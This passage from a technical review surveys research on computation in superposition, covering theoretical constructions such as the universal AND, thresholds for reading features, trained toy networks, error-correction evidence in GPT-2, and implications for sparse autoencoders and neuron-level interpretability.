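In the corrected version, Linsefors and Bushnaq spread each small neuron over several large ones, and no two small neurons from different networks share more than one large neuron. They also assume that small disturbances don't affect an inactive network, because its ReLUs still output 0. Noise remains only on neurons that an active network also uses. If the large network has d neurons per layer, each small network has w, and s small networks run at once, the large network can hold about d²/(s²w²) small ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms,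 a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could hold 10,000 small networks with ten neurons per layer each, if at most ten run at once. Together the small networks would have ten times as many neurons as the large one.

The largest errors appear only from the second layer onward, because the first layer's inputs can be arranged in whatever way works best. A toy model with a single computing layer therefore doesn't have to deal with them. When Linsefors coded a simple example by hand, she found that some details the mathematics left vague mattered in practice, such as how a small network filters out noise.

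### Exact thresholds for reading ANDs

All of these results give growth rates with unknown constants. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) works out the constants for a simpler problem. In this problem, m features are stored along random directions in d dimensions, and s of them, chosen at random, are present. Each pair of features has its own unit, which adds the two features' estimates and outputs an AND if the sum exceeds a threshold. Only the stored vector is in superposition, so d counts its dimensions, not the units that read it.

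The required d depends on the threshold and on what counts as success. The multiples of s·log m below apply when log s is much smaller than log m. The other figures are calculated from the fuller formulas for a million features with ten present.

| Requirement | Threshold fixed at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs goes to 0 | 16 s log m (about 2,600 dimensions) | 4 s log m (about 1,500) |
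| The chance that every output is right goes to 1 | 8 s log m (about 2,200) | 2 s log m (about 1,400) |

The best threshold is above 3/2 because absent features are far more numerous, so the most extreme errors among them are larger. The two requirements differ because one present feature with a very high estimate can cause errors in its pairs with many absent features at once. This is rare but greatly raises the average number of errors. In one extreme case, Li and colleagues simulated 4,096 random draws and every output was correct in all of them, although the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. At the sizes in the table, the four requirements differ by less than a factor of two, so the eightfold gap between the largest and smallest constants is a poor guide to networks of ordinary size.

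These figures also assume that the features present are chosen at random. With the threshold at 3/2, the requirement rises to the order of s² log m if an adversary who knows the directions picks the worst combination. This is close to the growth in Garg and colleagues' theorem about reading every combination of features accurately.

Li and colleagues also compared reading ANDs directly with recovering the individual features first. When m = s⁴, direct reading needs 50 s log s dimensions even with the best threshold. Recovering each feature as a clean 0 or 1 needs only 18 s log s dimensions, and ordinary gates can then compute the ANDs exactly. Recovering the features first requires an extra layer and, like the error-correction layers, removes the noise before the next computation.

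## Evidence from trained networks, and what it means for interpretability

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Several researchers have therefore trained small networks to compute more functions than there are neurons, then examined the weights.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues ran one such test in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). A network with 50 hidden neurons had to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs. Each neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so the obvious solution handles 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower squared error than this solution, which looked like computation in superposition.

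Later that year, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues instead traced the improvement to the way the residual connection mixed the inputs. The 100 inputs entered along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions overlap by about 0.03, each input reached the output with small amounts of the others mixed in. Correcting for this is equivalent to training the neurons to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where x is the list of inputs and M is a matrix that mixes them. The network beat the obvious solution because of the Mx term, and the advantage disappeared without M.

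Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim left out M and changed the loss in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). Each input was zero 98% of the time and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. With squared error, the network again learned only 50 of the 100 functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the obvious solution's loss was 28 times as high. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

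This fits Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's argument that squared error discourages superposition and that higher powers would penalise slight interference less.

After training, each input has strong positive weights (about 0.34) into five to seven neurons and weak negative weights (about −0.02) into the rest. Each neuron receives strong positive weights from 10 to 12 inputs. A positive input activates its strongly connected neurons, while a negative input pushes them below zero, where the ReLUs output zero. The output weights compute each function from roughly the same neurons. The outputs are about 19% too small, because shrinking them also shrinks the interference on the many outputs that should be 0.

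To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto a second input's set of neurons. For every pair of inputs with sets of equal size, the strongest output was then the one for the second input. The network therefore identifies an input by which neurons are active rather than how strongly.

They also rebuilt the network from the sets and three numbers: one weight for neurons in an input's set, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output weights. The rebuilt network's loss was 13% higher than the trained network's. With randomly drawn sets it was 90% higher, but with equal-sized, evenly shared sets that overlapped as little as possible it was 12% higher. So the exact sets hardly matter if their overlaps are small, and training finds better sets than a random draw.

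Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their network looks like an instance of the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, though they call the match suggestive rather than exact. The difference seems larger than they suggest. U-AND reads off the AND of two features by averaging the neurons that both features use, whereas in the trained network shared neurons only cause interference. Each of the trained network's outputs also depends on only one input, as in Anthropic's absolute-value experiment. The network computes twice as many nonlinear functions as it has neurons, but this isn't evidence that training finds circuits that combine features.

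Most of these tests also gave each input its own coordinate, or a direction in a space with plenty of dimensions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions, the network still handled all of them, but less evenly, with the standard deviation of the error across inputs rising from 3% to 20% of the mean. They did not check whether the network still used the same kind of code.

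Gibson's *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (2026) describes a similar code in a network that only has to mark which inputs are active, whatever their size. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that records an item by switching on several bits, which other items also use. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the two studies also leave nearly the same things unexplained, including why the weights within a set vary and why the trained networks beat hand-designed ones.

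In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found the same split between the two losses in a larger experiment, with 400 small networks of up to 400 neurons. When the networks were trained on squared error, no linear rule could reliably detect every feature, even with only one present. When they were trained on fourth-power error, every feature stayed detectable with up to about 4.5 present in the narrowest networks and 10.5 in the widest. The researchers had predicted 10.8 before training the widest networks. But the advantage over an untrained random code shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks grew, so training may add little to a random code in wide layers.

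### Networks trained on the universal AND

Newgas trained networks on U-AND, usually with 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features, three of which were present at a time. The loss was a weighted squared error that gave equal total weight to pairs with neither feature present, pairs with one and pairs with both. Without this weighting, the many pairs with neither would have dominated the loss.

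The networks did not learn the sparse construction, in which most weights are 0. Each neuron read every feature with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any two features x and y, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, their outputs are:

| Weights for x and y | Neither present | Only x | Only y | Both |
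|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (first + fourth − second − third) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. The read-off adds the groups whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others, as in Hänni and colleagues' proof for random layers. Other features add noise, which the read-off reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Every neuron contributes to every AND, and this remained true even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own neuron.

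Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that there were no trained toy models of computation in superposition before Gibson's. Newgas's networks seem to qualify, since they compute about five times as many ANDs as they have neurons. Newgas calls this "compressed computation" instead, because the inputs and outputs are not in superposition.

Newgas argues that training favors the dense circuit because it is less noisy. The variance of the dense circuit's read-offs is on the order of s²/d. The sparse construction's variance falls more slowly, as 1/√d, if its connection probability p follows Hänni and colleagues' formula. The argument seems right for very wide layers. But with Newgas's constants and three features present, the dense circuit is less noisy only if p is below about 3%, and for 100 features the formula gives a p that low only when the layer has more than roughly 470,000 neurons.

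The argument therefore doesn't explain what happened with 1,000 neurons. A simpler explanation may be that training starts from dense random weights, which already allow good read-offs, so there is little pressure to remove most connections.

The circuit also needs sparse inputs. Once ten or more of the 100 features were present, training began to settle on two worse solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than features. One outputs about 0.4(x + y), a linear read-off of the inputs. In the other, the first layer's weights stay at their random starting values and training changes only the read-offs.

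### Error correction in GPT-2

These networks have only one layer of neurons, so they can't show whether deep networks correct errors between layers, as the framework predicts. If deep networks do, a change to the activations should have almost no effect on the output until the change exceeds a certain size, and then the effect should appear suddenly.

Stefan Heimersheim and Mendel looked for signs of error correction in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They found plateaus around the model's activations, where small changes hardly affected the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction, which seems fair because a model could also be insensitive to small changes for reasons unrelated to superposition, such as already being very confident about the next word.

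Under the framework, a change in a random direction is a slight error in many features at once, which an error-correction layer should remove, but an equally large change along one feature's direction should switch that feature on. Finding plateaus that are wide in random directions and narrow along feature directions would be better evidence for the framework than finding plateaus alone, because this more specific pattern would be harder to explain otherwise.

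### Advice on sparse autoencoders

Based on their models, Hänni and colleagues thought that a layer of width d could probably store and compute with about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. They therefore recommended sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of that size. Early autoencoders had far smaller dictionaries, although Anthropic's in 2024 came closer to d².

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's theorem for deep circuits supports only about d^1.5 features. The d² figure relies on the limit set by the number of parameters, which Adler and Shavit's construction nearly reaches. At a width of 4,096, d² is about 17 million features and d^1.5 is about 260,000.

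Released dictionaries have far fewer than d² features, where d is the width. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices, mostly from sparse autoencoders, with widths from 576 to 4,096, and found between 4.5 and 85 directions per dimension. A dictionary of d² features would have 576 to 4,096 directions per dimension, while one of d^1.5 features would have 24 to 64. The largest released dictionaries are therefore about the size that the theorem supports.

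It is unclear whether much larger dictionaries would recover more of a network's real features. Shi and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature into several. They also cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A higher score from a larger dictionary may therefore not mean it has found more features. Hänni and colleagues add that a network may not use all the features an autoencoder finds, for the same reason that probes can read features the network does not use.

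Hänni and colleagues also recommended a different activation function. If features are ε-linearly represented, the estimate for an absent feature can be slightly above or below zero, and a ReLU removes only the negative errors. They proposed a filter that sets every value between −ε and ε to zero and leaves other values unchanged, or one that keeps only the largest positive and negative values.

Researchers have moved toward sparse autoencoders that set small activations to zero. Two widely used designs are JumpReLU, which zeroes values below a learned threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest. This is weak support for the framework, because thresholds also help correct an error in ReLU autoencoders, which underestimate the strength of active features because of the usual penalty for having many of them.

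Borobia and colleagues' measurements also raise a problem for the theory, which usually treats feature vectors as random directions. For m features in d dimensions, the average squared interference of a linear read-off is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For the three arrows in a plane, this minimum is 1/4, the square of their overlap of −1/2. With the best read-off, random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, but the 40 released matrices exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%.

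The excess arises because some directions are harder to separate from the rest than others. Compared with a random code of the same shape, every released matrix could have 4 to 40 fewer features present before some feature became impossible to detect reliably. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model were much closer to the minimum, so the unevenness seems to come from what the model learned, not from fitting an autoencoder. If the learned directions are the network's real features, estimates based on random directions are too optimistic for the features that are hardest to read. These are worst cases, however, and are weak evidence about typical inputs.

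### Interpreting neurons one at a time

Hänni and colleagues expected that networks making heavy use of superposition would have few sparse features confined to one or a few neurons. In their U-AND layer, each feature connects to many neurons. But computation in superposition does not require this. Adler and Shavit's construction represents each feature on only about log m neurons, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network used five to seven per feature.

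Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons. They found some neurons that represented a single feature, and some two-word phrases that no single neuron represented but a small group did. However, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that autoencoder features typically combine extremely many neurons. That agrees with the expectation, but a standard autoencoder is not penalised for spreading a direction over many neurons, so the spread may partly come from the method.

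The single-feature neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found don't look like U-AND neurons. In the example with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, each U-AND neuron connects to about 100 features and helps compute about 4,950 ANDs, without being dedicated to any one of them.

On any single input, even a neuron shared by many computations can seem to serve only one. If three features are present in the U-AND example, about 96% of the neurons that fire are connected to exactly two of them, so each contributes to only one AND on that input. Distinguishing a shared neuron from one that serves a single computation requires comparing its activity across many inputs.

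In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, listing the inputs in each neuron's set takes about 2,300 bits, and so does listing the neurons in each input's set, because both lists describe the same table. The objection that a neuron-by-neuron description of the U-AND layer can be shorter therefore does not apply to this network. The better reason to describe the network by its inputs is that each output uses one of them. This agrees with Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's reply that the right description depends on what later layers use.

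In *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni consider the same objection to their attention construction, that an attention head can be described exactly by multiplying each of d_head pairs of projections and adding the products. They answer that each projection is an arbitrary mixture of features with no short description.

### Continuous, dense and related features

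Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni left open whether real transformers compute in the way their framework describes. They listed three possibilities: superposition may not be the best way to think of the activations, transformers may use superposition but compute differently, or they may contain circuits similar to their constructions. Their rough calculations and experiments gave high interference at widths of a few hundred neurons. They hoped that trained networks would find similar algorithms with much better constants.

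The framework assumes that features are either present or absent, which may not be true of trained networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network shows that shared neurons can process continuous values, at least in one layer and for a simple function. Continuous values are harder to handle in a deep network because the framework corrects errors by rounding. If a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a layer can't distinguish a correct value of 0.63 from a value of 0.6 with an error of 0.03.

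Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni thought that present-or-absent features could probably describe them. A reader replied that these heads do many other things in real models and often respond to meaning as well as exact repetition, and guessed that most computation is closer to continuous.

Hänni and colleagues also say it is not yet established that even a significant fraction of a network's features are sparse. Networks may partly use dense features that combine to represent many things. Dense features would undermine the constructions more than continuous values in a single layer would, because all the constructions need most features to be absent. Hänni and colleagues are also unsure about ε-linear representation, because a full account of a real network might include features that no linear read-off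 can recover.

Relationships between features may matter too. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each wife and each husband in many married couples. If a single rotation maps every wife's feature vector to her husband's, an attention head can match all the couples by approximating that rotation. It can handle far more couples this way than by storing each pair separately. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni doubt that this particular relationship exists in real models, but think similar ones might.

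The simplest case is a head that looks for earlier words with the same features as the current one. "Find something similar" describes this head better than a long list of pairs, each matching a feature with itself. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni suggest that training could turn the list into the general rule. Each learned pair adds a term to the head's matrix, and if the feature vectors are random, the rescaled sum approaches the identity matrix as pairs accumulate. The head would then also match features it had never learned individually.
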